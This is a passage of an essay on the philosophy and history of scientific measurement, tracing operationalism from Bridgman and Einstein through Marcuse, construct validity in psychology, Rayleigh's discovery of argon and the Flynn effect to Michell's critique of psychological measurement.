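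The chemist John Frederic Daniell argued that the figures had to be wrong, without appealing to a better thermometer. Everyone who worked with silver crucibles knew from bitter experience "how very soon silver melts after it has attained a bright red heat". By Wedgwood's conversion, a crucible that had gained about 1,000 degrees on its way to red heat would have to gain another 3,640 before it melted. That should have taken far more fuel and a much stronger draught, but it did not. Daniell expressed this as a ratio, saying that silver could not melt at 4½ times red heat. The ratio means little because the zero of the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary, but the temperature differences support his argument. He added that iron hot enough to weld must be starting to melt, so the melting point of cast iron could not be more than 5,000 degrees above welding heat.

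Lindsay and Gillies held that we need a theory to tell whether two operations measure the same thing. Daniell had no worked-out theory of temperature, but relied on operations that are not measurements, such as stoking a fire and watching a crucible, and on rough assumptions about fuel and heat. Chang concludes that such operations can extend a concept's meaning from one temperature range to another even where no single thermometer covers both.

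The case supports Chang, but it also shows that strict operationalism would have prevented Daniell's criticism of Wedgwood. As long as the clay scale stood alone, "silver melts at 28" meant only that the clay indicated 28 when silver melted. Other potters could complain that the clay pieces were hard to reproduce, as the NYU notes say they were, but not that 28 was too high. Daniell could refute Wedgwood only once Wedgwood claimed to be measuring the same property as a mercury thermometer. Daniell's argument showed that the converted figures were much too high, but it did not supply the right ones. According to the NYU notes, Chang asks how anyone could be sure that the rival methods of the time were any better.

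Chang also credits Bridgman with wanting separate operations so that people could test more relations between independently measured quantities, a reason that has little to do with meaning. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ quantities, so adding a fifth instrument to four existing ones adds four comparisons to the original six. This is partly why Bridgman disliked the "diameter of an electron", which gave physicists nothing new to compare. On this reading, operational definitions help people discover unexpected relations. But somebody still has to make the comparisons, and a rule that every operation defines its own concept gives no guidance on which ones are worth making.

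### Concepts without operations of their own

Einstein had given Bridgman his model of an operational definition, and Bridgman was dismayed to find that Einstein did not stick to it. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the coordinates of an event are only labels, rather like house numbers. Ten quantities at each point, written $g_{ik}$, turn differences between labels into a measurable interval $ds$:

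$$ds^2 = \sum_{i,k} g_{ik}\,dx_i\,dx_k$$

How these quantities vary from place to place describes the curvature of space-time, and the curvature accounts for gravity. Bridgman doubted in 1927 that curvature was closely enough connected with experience. In 1936 he wrote that the arguments behind the theory "may some day become one of the puzzles of history", a passage that Heath (1951) copied out as an annotation in *Item 2093*. In 1949 he accused Einstein of carrying into general relativity the uncritical attitude that special relativity had exposed.

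One of Bridgman's worries was quite specific. The theory predicts that light from the Sun's surface will arrive slightly reddened, because time passes more slowly there. The wavelength should grow by a fraction

$$\frac{GM}{Rc^2} \approx 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $c$ is the speed of light, and $M$ and $R$ are the Sun's mass and radius. To test this, an astronomer treats a vibrating atom in the Sun as a clock. If she finds the shift, Bridgman asked, has she shown that general relativity is true, or that an atom is a clock, or only that atoms are somehow connected with their surroundings?

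Einstein (1949), in *Einstein's Reply to Criticisms*, answered Bridgman that a physical theory need only imply some assertions that can be tested "operationally". No theory has ever consisted entirely of such assertions, he wrote, and none needs to. He had explained his reasons a few pages earlier in an imaginary conversation about geometry. To measure a distance with a rod, a physicist must correct for the rod's temperature and strain. The laws she uses for the correction already assume a geometry, so she can only test geometry and physics together.

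Einstein was closer to Bridgman than this suggests. In the same reply, discussing cosmology, he wrote that everything finally depends on whether a line in an atom's spectrum can serve as a measure of the interval $ds$, which is nearly Bridgman's question about atoms and clocks. Einstein said that answering yes had made it psychologically possible for him to invent general relativity, though the theory did not logically require that answer. He could use an operation to find a theory without making the operation part of the theory's meaning. *Probability Theories with Dynamic Causal Structure* compares operationalism to scaffolding that physicists may take down when the theory is finished. *Operationalism, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (2026) likewise defends it as an opportunistic method, which is less limiting than a philosophy of meaning.

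Like Bridgman, the physicist Werner Heisenberg was surprised by Einstein's views. He tried to build quantum theory from observable quantities alone, believing that he was following Einstein's example. *Agency under indefinite causality* (2025) retells his memory of Einstein's objection, "It is the theory which decides what we can observe." *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (2025) takes this as evidence against the common story that Einstein replaced Newton's ideas of space and time with operational definitions. But Heisenberg was recalling a conversation from long before, and Einstein's own popular book refuses to call distant events simultaneous without a test. The objection and the book are consistent if Einstein demanded a test for simultaneity because that concept was causing trouble, and never thought that every concept needed one.

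His remark to Heisenberg applies directly to discovery. General relativity predicted gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space-time, which physicists detected in 2015 with instruments several kilometres long. Nobody would have built such instruments without a theory that described the waves and how faint they would be. A physicist who refused to speak of curvature until she had an operation for measuring it would have had no reason to look for such an operation.

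Henry Margenau, a physicist at Yale, raised a different objection. Quantum mechanics describes a particle's state with a wave function, and no single measurement corresponds to it. According to a review of Margenau's book published by the American Institute of Physics, even a particle's "position" now requires averaging a great many observations. Physicists do this averaging on paper, and Margenau asked whether it counts as an operation. If it doesn't, requiring operational definitions is too restrictive, because it excludes the wave function and perhaps even counting, which a surveyor has to do to measure a distance with a rod. If it does, the requirement is trivial, because any theorist who writes down symbols is carrying out operations. Psychologists had the same problem. They wanted to exclude people's descriptions of their own minds, but their experiments relied on spoken instructions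 and answers, which are hardly more physical.

Bridgman conceded most of this. He accepted "paper-and-pencil" operations, and said that operationalism left theorists free to explore any idea they liked, provided that the theory eventually connected to instruments somewhere. He had already accepted in 1927 that the stress inside a solid beam is a good concept, although nobody can put a gauge there. He thought that stress was real because people can determine it by several different operations, but he denied that the electric field was real, because people can detect it only through the forces on charges that define it.

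Lindsay pointed out that Bridgman's position was now the same as Einstein's. Critics complained that it had become a platitude, since scientists would already have rejected a theory with no bearing on anything observable. As Schlesinger reports the complaint, these critics admitted that the stricter version did affect research. Psychologists who distrusted talk of private thoughts looked for something observable instead, which led them to results about subaudible speech, the silent movements of speech that can accompany thinking. Their distrust closed off some questions, but without it they might have ignored this phenomenon. This is an argument for sometimes working as a strict operationalist would, even without believing the operationalist theory of meaning.

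Schlesinger answers the complaint by arguing that the operational outlook still affects what scientists expect to find. Electromagnetic forces have quite different sources from mechanical ones, so there were good reasons to expect them to behave differently. But people who regarded mass times acceleration as force itself, rather than as a sign of it, took it for granted that electromagnetic forces would obey all of Newton's laws. Such an expectation can suggest what to test, though only experiments can show whether it is right.

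### Marcuse on wages and elections

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse feared that operational definitions would stop people from criticising their society. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he comes closer than any other critic to claiming that measurement only confirms what is already there. He begins with a study of workers at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works factory.

The Hawthorne researchers collected complaints such as "the washrooms are unsanitary" and found them too vague to use. They translated each complaint into a statement about a particular occasion, for example that a worker had gone into a certain washroom and found dirt in the washbowl. The company could then act on the complaints, and it campaigned against spitting on the floor and put an attendant in the washrooms.

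They treated complaints about pay the same way. A worker whom they called B said that the piece rates on his job were too low. In an interview, they learned that his wife was in hospital and that he was worried about the doctor's bills. They concluded that he was really complaining that his earnings did not cover his present debts. Marcuse compares this translated statement, which is about B, with "wages are too low", which is about everyone who earns wages and is a charge against the whole arrangement. If the company helps B with his bills, the complaint goes away without anyone having considered whether wages are too low.

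Marcuse admits that the washrooms and other conditions improved, and that B may have been thinking only of himself. He objects that B's sentence claimed more than the translation kept. He is right, but the fault lies mainly in the operation the researchers chose. They found out why B was complaining and treated the reason as if it were the complaint. They could have compared the factory's piece rates with those elsewhere or with local rents, or counted how many of its workers could not pay for a month in hospital. If most could not, B's bills would have been evidence for his complaint.

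Marcuse would probably answer that a company is unlikely to pay for that count. He says the researchers' job was to train supervisors, which leaves little room for criticising wages in general. This is a serious worry about who chooses the operations, but it doesn't depend on Bridgman's doctrine. Marcuse also thinks that no set of operations can define a general concept such as wages. He has a point about "too low", at least, because a wage is too low only by some standard, and payroll figures don't supply one.

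His second example is a study of the American election of 1952 by Morris Janowitz and Dwaine Marvick, who wanted to judge how far it expressed the democratic process. They considered two definitions of democracy. On the "mandate" theory, voters give their representatives clear instructions and use elections to make sure that the representatives obey. The authors rejected this as unrealistic, because American voters were unlikely to hold such well-formed opinions. They chose the "competitive" theory instead, in which voters select between candidates who compete for office, and gave it three criteria:

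1. Rival candidates compete throughout the constituency, and voters can choose between at least two with a reasonable chance of winning.
2. Both parties try to keep their regular voters, recruit independents and win over their opponents' supporters.
3. Both parties try hard to win this election and also to improve their chances in later ones.

Marcuse observes that this is a fairly accurate description of the American elections of 1952. The study's standard came from the same elections it was used to judge, so he calls the study "locked" and "circular and self-validating". This is like setting a thermometer to read 100 in a pot of water and then using it to check whether the water is boiling.

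Yet Marcuse concedes that the study could still have produced different answers, since an election can meet the criteria more or less fully. Janowitz and Marvick concluded that there was more genuine consent in 1952 than casual impressions suggested, though they also found some manipulation. So even in his chosen example, the researchers learned something new by measuring. But he says they could not ask whether the voters' consent was itself a product of manipulation.

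None of the three criteria covers who is allowed to vote, which is a stronger example than the one Marcuse gives. In 1952 only about a fifth of Black adults in the American South were registered, largely because officials and white neighbours used tests, taxes and threats to keep the rest away. An election could meet all three criteria while shutting these people out. Anyone who meant more by "democratic" than the criteria could have seen this at once and added a fourth.

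The mandate theory, too, is easier to define operationally than Marcuse suggests. Researchers can ask people what they want and check whether their representatives do it. Political scientists have since compared opinion polls with government policy on many issues. If most voters had no settled opinions, that would be a finding about American democracy, but Janowitz and Marvick treated it as a reason to drop the definition.

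Marcuse's last example is a study by Julian Woodward and Elmo Roper, who defined "political activity" as five kinds of behaviour, including voting, supporting pressure groups and writing to legislators. He objects that the list omits dealings between corporations and the government, and the influence of large media companies on public opinion. Here again, a longer list or a second study would answer much of his objection.

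Most of Marcuse's complaints about Hawthorne, political activity and the missing voters concern bad choices rather than operational definition itself, because a better operation would meet them. A better operation would not help a researcher who insists that "democratic" means whatever her present criteria measure. If told about the unregistered voters, she could agree to study a second concept, but not that her first study had left anything out. She is in the same position as the person with the water thermometer, for the reason Gillies gave. Janowitz and Marvick could have avoided this by treating their three criteria as a provisional measure of democracy, which the criteria themselves allowed.

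## Measuring one property in several ways, 1955 to 1961

Treating a measure as provisional helps only if people can find out when it is wrong. Physicists could usually compare one instrument with another, but psychologists had no comparable instrument for checking an anxiety questionnaire, and a psychiatrist's opinion of the same patients might be no better than the questionnaire.

From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. Its main new idea was construct validity, which two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They argued that a psychologist with a theory of hunger almost certainly means more by "hunger" than the time since an animal last ate, which was Tolman's measure. If she thinks of hunger as a need of the animal's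 tissues, she will also want to know how much energy the animal has used.

### Tying a construct to predictions

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a psychologist who takes anxiety to be more than a test score should say what more it is by stating the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect anxiety with observable things, such as sweating, and others connect it with further constructs. They called the system of laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. A construct has a place in science only if at least some of its laws involve observable things.

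Their example is an imaginary test X. Students' scores on it correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise exactly in step, and 0 means that neither helps predict the other along a straight line.) A psychologist who claims only that X predicts this sweating has not interpreted the test, so nobody can dispute her interpretation. But once she claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, somebody can object that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. To settle this, she needs more results:

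| Compared with scores on test X | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sweating at news of a failed exam | 0.50 |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | 0.45 |
| Loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
| Scores on an existing anxiety scale | 0.68 |
| Social class, vocational aims and values | Negligible |

The last row matters as much as the others because, if X measured ambition, students with high scores should have had different aims and values from the rest.

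### A failed prediction

Suppose the psychologist's theory also implies that hurrying harms anxious people more than calm ones. She gives test X to 200 students and then sets them two arithmetic papers, one with a strict time limit. The students with high scores should lose more marks under the time limit, but they don't. Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations, each of which calls for a different response:

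1. The test does not measure anxiety. Perhaps it measures how willing people are to admit to worries. She can write a new test or score the old one differently, but then has to validate it on fresh data.
2. The theory is wrong. Perhaps there are two kinds of anxiety, and only one of them interferes with arithmetic. She can divide the concept, but again she needs fresh data to test the new version.
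3. The experiment did not test the prediction. Perhaps the time limit was so generous that nobody felt hurried. She should do the experiment properly and report nothing in the meantime.

She can't tell from the result alone which explanation is right, much as Einstein's physicist could test geometry and physics only together. Cronbach and Meehl give an example from the Rorschach test, in which patients describe what they see in inkblots. Orthodox psychoanalysts traced paranoia to repressed homosexuality, and some clinicians believed they could recognise signs of homosexuality in the descriptions. If paranoid patients show no more of these signs than other people, the fault could lie with the theory or with the signs, both of which psychologists have since given up.

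This freedom makes it easy to protect a favourite test. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a test's inventor may blame the theory, and that "This way lies delusion" unless he goes on to work with a better one. Their demand for fresh data stops him from fitting the theory to results he has already seen, but it sets no point at which he should give up. A stubborn inventor could keep dividing anxiety into further kinds. The best guide is the rest of the evidence. If X has already predicted many very different things correctly, one failure is more likely to be the theory's fault.

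Psychologists can even come to trust a test over the standard they first used to judge it. They accepted Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because the scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would look for what was holding back his schoolwork or misleading his teachers. They could not have done this if "intelligent" simply meant "bright in the opinion of teachers". But relying on the network can also lead psychologists to keep a bad test, because three teachers who see a child every day might well notice something the test misses.

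### Finding more in a test than its makers put there

Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a construct can change as results come in. Someone builds an intelligence test from seven tasks and finds that scores on four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, correlate, while scores on reaction time and two others do not. She decides that intelligence is skill with words. She then finds that people who do well on the four tasks also do well at arranging blocks, even when the examiner gives the instructions in mime. She has to revise her idea of intelligence again, although she chose every task herself.

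Cronbach and Meehl's best real example is a scale in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. Its makers derived the scale from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with "psychopathic personality". Other researchers then found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, students whose classmates thought them irresponsible, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors described them as not shy. Cronbach and Meehl challenged readers to write a short description that would cover "both trigger-happy hunters and Broadway actors".

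This comes close to finding a property that nobody had named. People had to give the test to groups it was not built for and then think about what those groups had in common, because no single score revealed the property. Cronbach and Meehl add that any clinician who knew the scale could have guessed these results, so clinicians already had a rough idea of the trait that went well beyond the original patients. Defining the trait by one of its signs, such as hunting accidents, would have discarded that idea. They complained that psychologists were doing this kind of research while professing an operational method that "would force research into a mold it does not fit".

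### Separating the trait from the method

A test of anxiety may correlate with other tests for the wrong reason. If all of them are questionnaires, people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on every one. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed detecting this by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations.

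Suppose she measures anxiety and sociability in a few hundred people. Each person fills in a questionnaire with statements such as "I often worry" and "I enjoy parties", and a friend also rates each person on both traits. She gets these correlations, where the figures in brackets come from repeating the same measurement:

| | Anxiety, self | Sociability, self | Anxiety, friend | Sociability, friend |
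|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, self | (0.90) | | | |
| Sociability, self | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Anxiety, friend | 0.30 | 0.00 | (0.90) | |
| Sociability, friend | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | (0.90) |

With only the questionnaire, she would have been pleased. People get nearly the same scores the second time, and she seems to have discovered that anxious people are sociable. But this relation disappears when she compares people's own reports of their anxiety with their friends' ratings of their sociability. A simple model accounts for the whole grid:

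$$\text{score} = \sqrt{0.30}\,T + \sqrt{0.60}\,M + \sqrt{0.10}\,E$$

Here $T$ is the person's level of the trait, $M$ is the effect of the method and $E$ is chance, all on the same scale and unrelated to one another. $M$ might be a habit of agreeing with statements on the questionnaire, or some friends' tendency to give high marks for everything in the ratings. Two scores that share only the trait correlate at 0.30, and two that share only the method correlate at 0.60. The method therefore accounts for twice as much of the variation in the scores as the trait does. Repeating the questionnaire could never reveal this, because the trait and the habit both persist and together produce a single correlation of 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90.

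Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a grid. The first asks for convergent evidence, and the other three for discriminant evidence.

1. Two measures of the same trait should clearly agree. Here 0.30 is enough, given a few hundred people.
2. They should agree more closely than measures that share neither trait nor method. They do, since 0.30 is more than 0.
3. They should agree more closely than measures of different traits by one method. They don't, since 0.30 is less than 0.60.
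4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods the psychologist uses. She needs at least three traits to check this.

Real data often looked worse than the invented grid. In one study, an apparent general attitude to authority came mostly from the interview used to measure it. People who spoke well of their fathers in the interview also tended to speak well of their bosses, with a correlation of 0.64. But when the researchers measured one attitude by interview and the other with a checklist of descriptive words, the correlation was only 0.19 or 0.08, depending on which attitude was measured by interview. The two methods did not even agree on attitudes to the boss, where their results correlated at −0.10.

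Measurements of rats had the same problem. In a 1937 study, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured by how much a rat ran in an activity wheel. This was about as high as the correlation between repeated wheel measurements of either one. Hunger measured in the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box, where a rat has to cross a barrier to reach a reward. An experimenter who defined hunger by wheel running would therefore have been measuring, to a large extent, a rat's general tendency to run in the wheel.

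The best ratings Campbell and Fiske could find came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. The trainees' self-ratings correlated with their teammates' ratings at 0.46 for assertiveness, but at only 0.14 for "unshakable poise".

Tests can also fail because they agree too closely with tests of something else. Three parts of a well-known test of social intelligence correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the matching part of a test of ordinary mental ability. These results did not support the idea that social intelligence is a separate ability.

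Campbell and Fiske then rearranged the same correlations. They treated comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as two methods of measuring them, and found some evidence for both traits. Whether something counts as a trait or a method therefore depends on what the tester wants to know. The habit of agreeing with statements is a nuisance to someone studying anxiety, but someone else may want to study the habit. A grid can show signs of a property that its designers never meant to measure, though they still have to work out what the property is. Marsh and colleagues, who have developed an extended version of the approach, say psychologists still cite it widely.

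Campbell and Fiske called their approach "multiple operationalism". They quoted Bridgman's rule that two sets of operations define two concepts, but rejected it for psychology at its stage of development then, because a psychologist with only one method cannot separate the trait from the method. They asked only for some agreement between methods. Bridgman had wanted agreement within experimental error, so by his standard a correlation of 0.30 would be a reason to use two names. That would be reasonable, because a correlation that low shows the two measures have something in common but is a poor reason to substitute one for the other.

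### Two weights for nitrogen

The physicist Lord Rayleigh had used the same approach in the 1890s to find the density of nitrogen. He filled a glass globe with the gas at a standard temperature and pressure and weighed it. At first he got the nitrogen by bubbling air through ammonia and passing it through a red-hot tube, where the oxygen combined with the ammonia's hydrogen to form water. In his 1895 lecture *Argon*, Rayleigh recalled that his results agreed so well that he thought the work was complete, but then he reflected that it is always better to use more than one method. He removed the oxygen with red-hot copper instead, and the nitrogen was one part in a thousand heavier.

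Rayleigh asked the readers of *Nature* for help in an 1892 letter, *Density of Nitrogen*. His two samples of nitrogen differed in density by far more than his experimental errors could explain. If leftover oxygen had made one gas too heavy, that gas would have to contain nearly one per cent oxygen, and he could detect none. If hydrogen had made the other too light, adding hydrogen to the heavy gas should have lightened it too. He tried this, and the weight did not change, because his apparatus removed the hydrogen.

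His next step was to make the discrepancy bigger. Three molecules of oxygen react with four of ammonia and release two of nitrogen. Air has about 21 molecules of oxygen for every 79 of nitrogen, so removing the oxygen adds 14 molecules of nitrogen from the ammonia, about a seventh of the total. Rayleigh replaced the air with pure oxygen, so that all of the nitrogen came from ammonia. The difference grew about fivefold, to half of one per cent. He then made nitrogen from other compounds, and the weights in grams fell into two groups:

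| Nitrogen from air | Grams | Nitrogen from compounds | Grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen removed by hot copper | 2.3103 | Nitric oxide | 2.3001 |
| By hot iron | 2.3100 | Nitrous oxide | 2.2990 |
| By ferrous hydrate, without heat | 2.3102 | Ammonium nitrite, purified hot | 2.2987 |
| | | Urea | 2.2985 |
| | | Ammonium nitrite, purified cold | 2.2987 |
| Mean | 2.3102 | Mean | 2.2990 |

At first Rayleigh suspected that some molecules in the lighter gas had split into single atoms. Such atoms should soon recombine, but a sample weighed the same after eight months. In the 1895 paper that he wrote with the chemist William Ramsay, which Rayleigh (1903) reprinted in *Scientific Papers*, they also considered whether the lighter gas could be a mixture. That would mean two kinds of nitric acid, which conflicted with careful work on the weight of its atoms. The simplest remaining explanation was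 that air contains another, heavier gas. If this gas makes up a fraction $x$ of the "nitrogen" from air and is $r$ times as dense as nitrogen, then

$$x(r-1)=\frac{2.3102-2.2990}{2.2990}\approx 0.0049$$

A gas twice as dense as nitrogen would have to make up 0.5 per cent, and one 1.5 times as dense would have to make up 1 per cent, but weighing could not distinguish between these possibilities.

To isolate the gas, Rayleigh used electric sparks to combine the nitrogen with oxygen, and Ramsay absorbed the nitrogen with red-hot magnesium. Both were left with an unreactive gas, which they called argon. Ramsay found that it was 19.9 times as dense as hydrogen, compared with 14 for nitrogen. With these figures, the equation gives about 1.2 per cent, close to the one per cent or so that they extracted. They also turned the nitrogen that the magnesium had absorbed into ammonia, then released it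 again. A globe of this nitrogen weighed 2.2992 grams, almost the same as nitrogen from compounds, although it had come from the air.

### Whether a strict operationalist would have been puzzled

A strict operationalist could have done all of Rayleigh's weighing. She would have followed Bridgman's rule and given the two gases different names as soon as she found that their weights differed. Rayleigh did the same when he began to write of "atmospheric" and "chemical" nitrogen, and he was right to, because the gases were different. In this respect, she would have done better by following the rule than by carelessly assuming that both gases were the same.

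But once she had named them, she would have had no contradiction to resolve. Oxygen is about 14 per cent denser than nitrogen, and nobody looks for a hidden ingredient to explain the difference. A difference of half of one per cent puzzled Rayleigh only because he believed that both procedures produced the same substance, so at least one of them must have gone wrong. If the copper method defined the word "nitrogen", she could not say that it had failed to produce pure nitrogen, for the reason Gillies gave.

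She might still have become curious about why her two gases differed in weight when they behaved almost identically in chemical reactions. She would also have seen that the difference grew with the share of nitrogen that came from ammonia. A patient operationalist could therefore have found argon by following up relations between her measurements. Rayleigh had a stronger reason to look, because he thought something had to be wrong.

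### Kuhn's doubt about numbers

In 1961 Thomas Kuhn argued that measurement seldom leads to discoveries unless scientists already have a theory precise enough for the numbers to contradict. One of his reasons, which Fisher highlights in *Kuhn and Measurement*, is that scientists often cannot get good numbers until they know which numbers to expect. Another follows from the joke "law" about unexpected numbers that Bokulich and Bocchi discuss. A scientist who investigated every discrepancy would never finish, so she needs a theory to judge which ones are too large to ignore.

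Rayleigh and Ramsay ignored some discrepancies themselves. The first nitrogen they released from urea weighed even more than nitrogen from air. They concluded that it was impure, and did not announce another new gas, because it attacked the mercury in their pump and smelled like a dead rat. They cleaned it with hot metal, and the 2.2985 grams in the table is the weight of the cleaned gas.

The case of Henry Cavendish also supports Kuhn. In 1785 Cavendish wondered whether all the nitrogen in air was of one kind. He used sparks to combine it with oxygen for days, until only a small bubble remained. He concluded that if any part of the nitrogen differed from the rest, it was no more than 1/120 of the whole. The bubble was probably mostly argon, but he had no reason to expect that amount of leftover gas, and chemists did not follow it up for more than a century.

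If Rayleigh had weighed only nitrogen from air, theory and earlier measurements would have given him little reason to doubt the result. According to the editor's notes to his lecture, he was weighing gases to test Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. On a scale where oxygen is 16, nitrogen from compounds gave 14.003, which fits the hypothesis well, while nitrogen from air would have given about 14.07, which does not. But other elements had already failed to fit, so one more failure would have caused little surprise. The best chemical measurement of the time, by Jean Stas, was 14.049, which is closer to the figure for the contaminated gas from air.

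Rayleigh was alerted by a simpler assumption, that a pure gas weighs the same however a chemist makes it. This predicts that two methods will give exactly the same weight, without predicting what that weight is. So Kuhn was right that Rayleigh needed a precise expectation, but Rayleigh did not need a theory of how heavy nitrogen should be. That is encouraging for psychologists, who rarely have theories that predict a score. But their expectation is much less precise than his, because nobody thinks a questionnaire and a friend's rating should agree perfectly.

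According to Schindler's *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, Kuhn also held that a discovery requires finding out both that something exists and what it is. The weights were good evidence that air contained something else, but many different gases would have fitted them. Some chemists suggested that argon was nitrogen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. That gas would be 21 times as dense as hydrogen. Ramsay's samples were 20 times as dense, so they would have had to contain about 14 per cent ordinary nitrogen. Even a tenth of that would have shown up in the colours of light from the glowing gas. The speed of sound in argon also suggested that its molecules were single atoms. Rayleigh and Ramsay publicly suggested that argon was an element only after they had measured that speed.

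### Errors that all the methods share

Using several methods exposes an error only if the error affects them differently. In the invented grid, suppose that the traits contributed nothing to the scores, but the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.50. Questionnaire scores for anxiety would still correlate with friends' ratings of anxiety at 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. The grid would reveal the problem, because questionnaire scores for anxiety would also correlate with friends' ratings of sociability at 0.30, instead of at zero as in the original grid.

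The grid would not reveal an error that the methods share for only one trait. Friends may judge how anxious someone is mainly by how often she says she is worried. Someone who exaggerates her worries would get high anxiety scores from both her own report and her friends' ratings, and the two methods would appear to agree about her anxiety. Measuring how much her palms sweat might expose the mistake, but asking a second friend probably would not. Several AI benchmarks could similarly agree because they use the same model to mark answers. A zero correlation in the grid can also mislead. Campbell and Fiske point out that it can arise when two traits are negatively related and the methods share an error that hides this, which could easily happen with anxiety and sociability.

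Rayleigh's three ways of removing oxygen from air agreed to within about one part in 8,000, and all three gave a weight for nitrogen that was half of one per cent too high. Their agreement still made leftover oxygen an unlikely explanation, since hot copper, hot iron and cold ferrous hydrate would hardly all leave the same amount behind. But none of them removed argon, so chemists could have added more ways of removing oxygen and still got the same wrong weight.

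## Realists and defenders of a milder operationalism, 1987 to 2025

### Rising scores in fourteen nations

Intelligence tests agreed with one another well enough for Boring to use one name for whatever they measured. In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn published figures suggesting that the tests might also share an error.

An IQ score shows how a person did on a test compared with other people. The test's makers give it to a large sample, set the average score to 100, and repeat this with a new sample every decade or two. The average therefore stays near 100 even if people's abilities change, just as the average day could not get longer in seconds while the second was defined as a fraction of it. To detect a change, Flynn looked for countries where two generations had taken the same test and compared how many questions they answered correctly. He wrote to scholars in dozens of countries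 and graded the evidence they sent. He trusted it most if nearly everyone of a certain age had taken the test, if the questions had not changed and depended little on schooling, and if the people were old enough for their performance to have peaked.

Flynn's best evidence came from the Dutch army, which tested almost every 18-year-old man on 40 puzzles that involved choosing the shape that completes a pattern. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, he described the figures as "a bombshell in my letterbox", which he found one Saturday in November 1984.

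| Year of test | Men who solved more than 24 of the 40 puzzles |
|---|---|
| 1952 | 31.2% |
| 1962 | 46.4% |
| 1972 | 63.2% |
| 1981–82 | 82.2% |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a mark of 24 was 0.49 standard deviations above the average in 1952 and 0.92 below it thirty years later, so the average rose by 1.41 standard deviations. That is about 21 IQ points, since IQ scales usually count 15 points to a standard deviation. Across the 14 nations, Flynn found gains of between 5 and 25 points in a single generation. In Norway, scores on a test of patterns rose while scores on other tests fell.

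Flynn did not believe that Dutchmen had become far more intelligent than their fathers, as their test scores would imply if intelligence is what the tests test. Only about one person in 2,300 scores above 150 when the average is 100. After a rise of 20 points, about one in 44 would, giving the Netherlands some fifty times as many potential geniuses. Flynn searched Dutch and French periodicals and found no mention of this, and the number of patented inventions had fallen. He concluded that the tests measured an ability to solve abstract problems that has only a weak causal link to intelligence.

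His reasoning has four steps:

1. Scores rose by about 20 points in a generation.
2. If intelligence had risen that much, people would have noticed the effects, such as a flood of inventions.
3. Nobody noticed any.
4. So intelligence did not rise as much as the scores did.

Step 2 makes sense only if intelligence is something more than the test score. A strict operationalist could accept all of Flynn's figures, but she would have to conclude that intelligence had risen steeply and that it matters less for inventing things than people had thought. The first finding is an unexpected value and the second an unexpected relation, but she could not also find that the test is at fault without giving up strict operationalism.

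Step 2 is also the easiest to doubt. Nobody knows how many more inventions a more intelligent country should produce, and the number of patents depends on laws and industries as well as on intelligence. Flynn later gave a less dismissive account, arguing that people had grown used to sorting things into abstract categories and reasoning about imaginary cases. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns points on the test is that both are mammals. On this account, the tests detected a real change in how people think. They might still rank people within one generation fairly well, but they are a poor way to compare generations.

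### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Flynn's figure of 21 points depends on the assumption that IQ points are equal amounts of something, as centimetres are. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has objected for decades that psychologists never checked this assumption.

Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, sets out what an attribute must be like to be measurable. Any two different lengths differ by a third length, and lengths add up to the same total in any order, so a rod that exactly spans two shorter rods laid end to end still spans them if they are swapped. Because lengths have this kind of structure, any two stand in a numerical ratio, and measuring a length means finding or estimating its ratio to another. Nobody can lay two temperatures end to end, so physicists have only indirect evidence that temperature has the same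 structure, and Michell argues that it might have lacked it. Scientists have to investigate whether an attribute is a quantity, and he thinks they should do so before they build instruments to measure it.

Being able to put people in order is not enough for measurement. Suppose a teacher ranks pupils by whether they can count, work with fractions or prove theorems. The order is clear, but the difference between the first and second pupils may not be of the same kind as the difference between the second and third. Alfred Binet seems to have thought of intelligence in this way. Michell (2012) reports in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* that Binet claimed his scale did not measure intelligence and only classified people within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities.

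The difference can change a study's result. Suppose two pupils in one class both score 16 on a test, and two in another class score 1 and 36. The second class has the higher average, 18.5 against 16. But if only the order of the scores means anything, their square roots would work just as well, because they keep the four pupils in the same order. The first class then has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. The designers determine which class does better when they choose how to number the scores, perhaps without knowing it.

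Michell blames S. S. Stevens for the neglect. In 1946 Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, which includes numbering a football team's shirts. He had a reason to want a broad definition, because a British committee had recently denied that his loudness scale measured anything. Michell searched the psychology library of a European university and found 44 books that defined measurement. Of these, 39 followed Stevens's pattern, and none came close to the definition physicists use. Under Stevens's definition, a researcher is measuring as soon as she has a rule for assigning numbers, so she can never discover that her attribute does not come in amounts.

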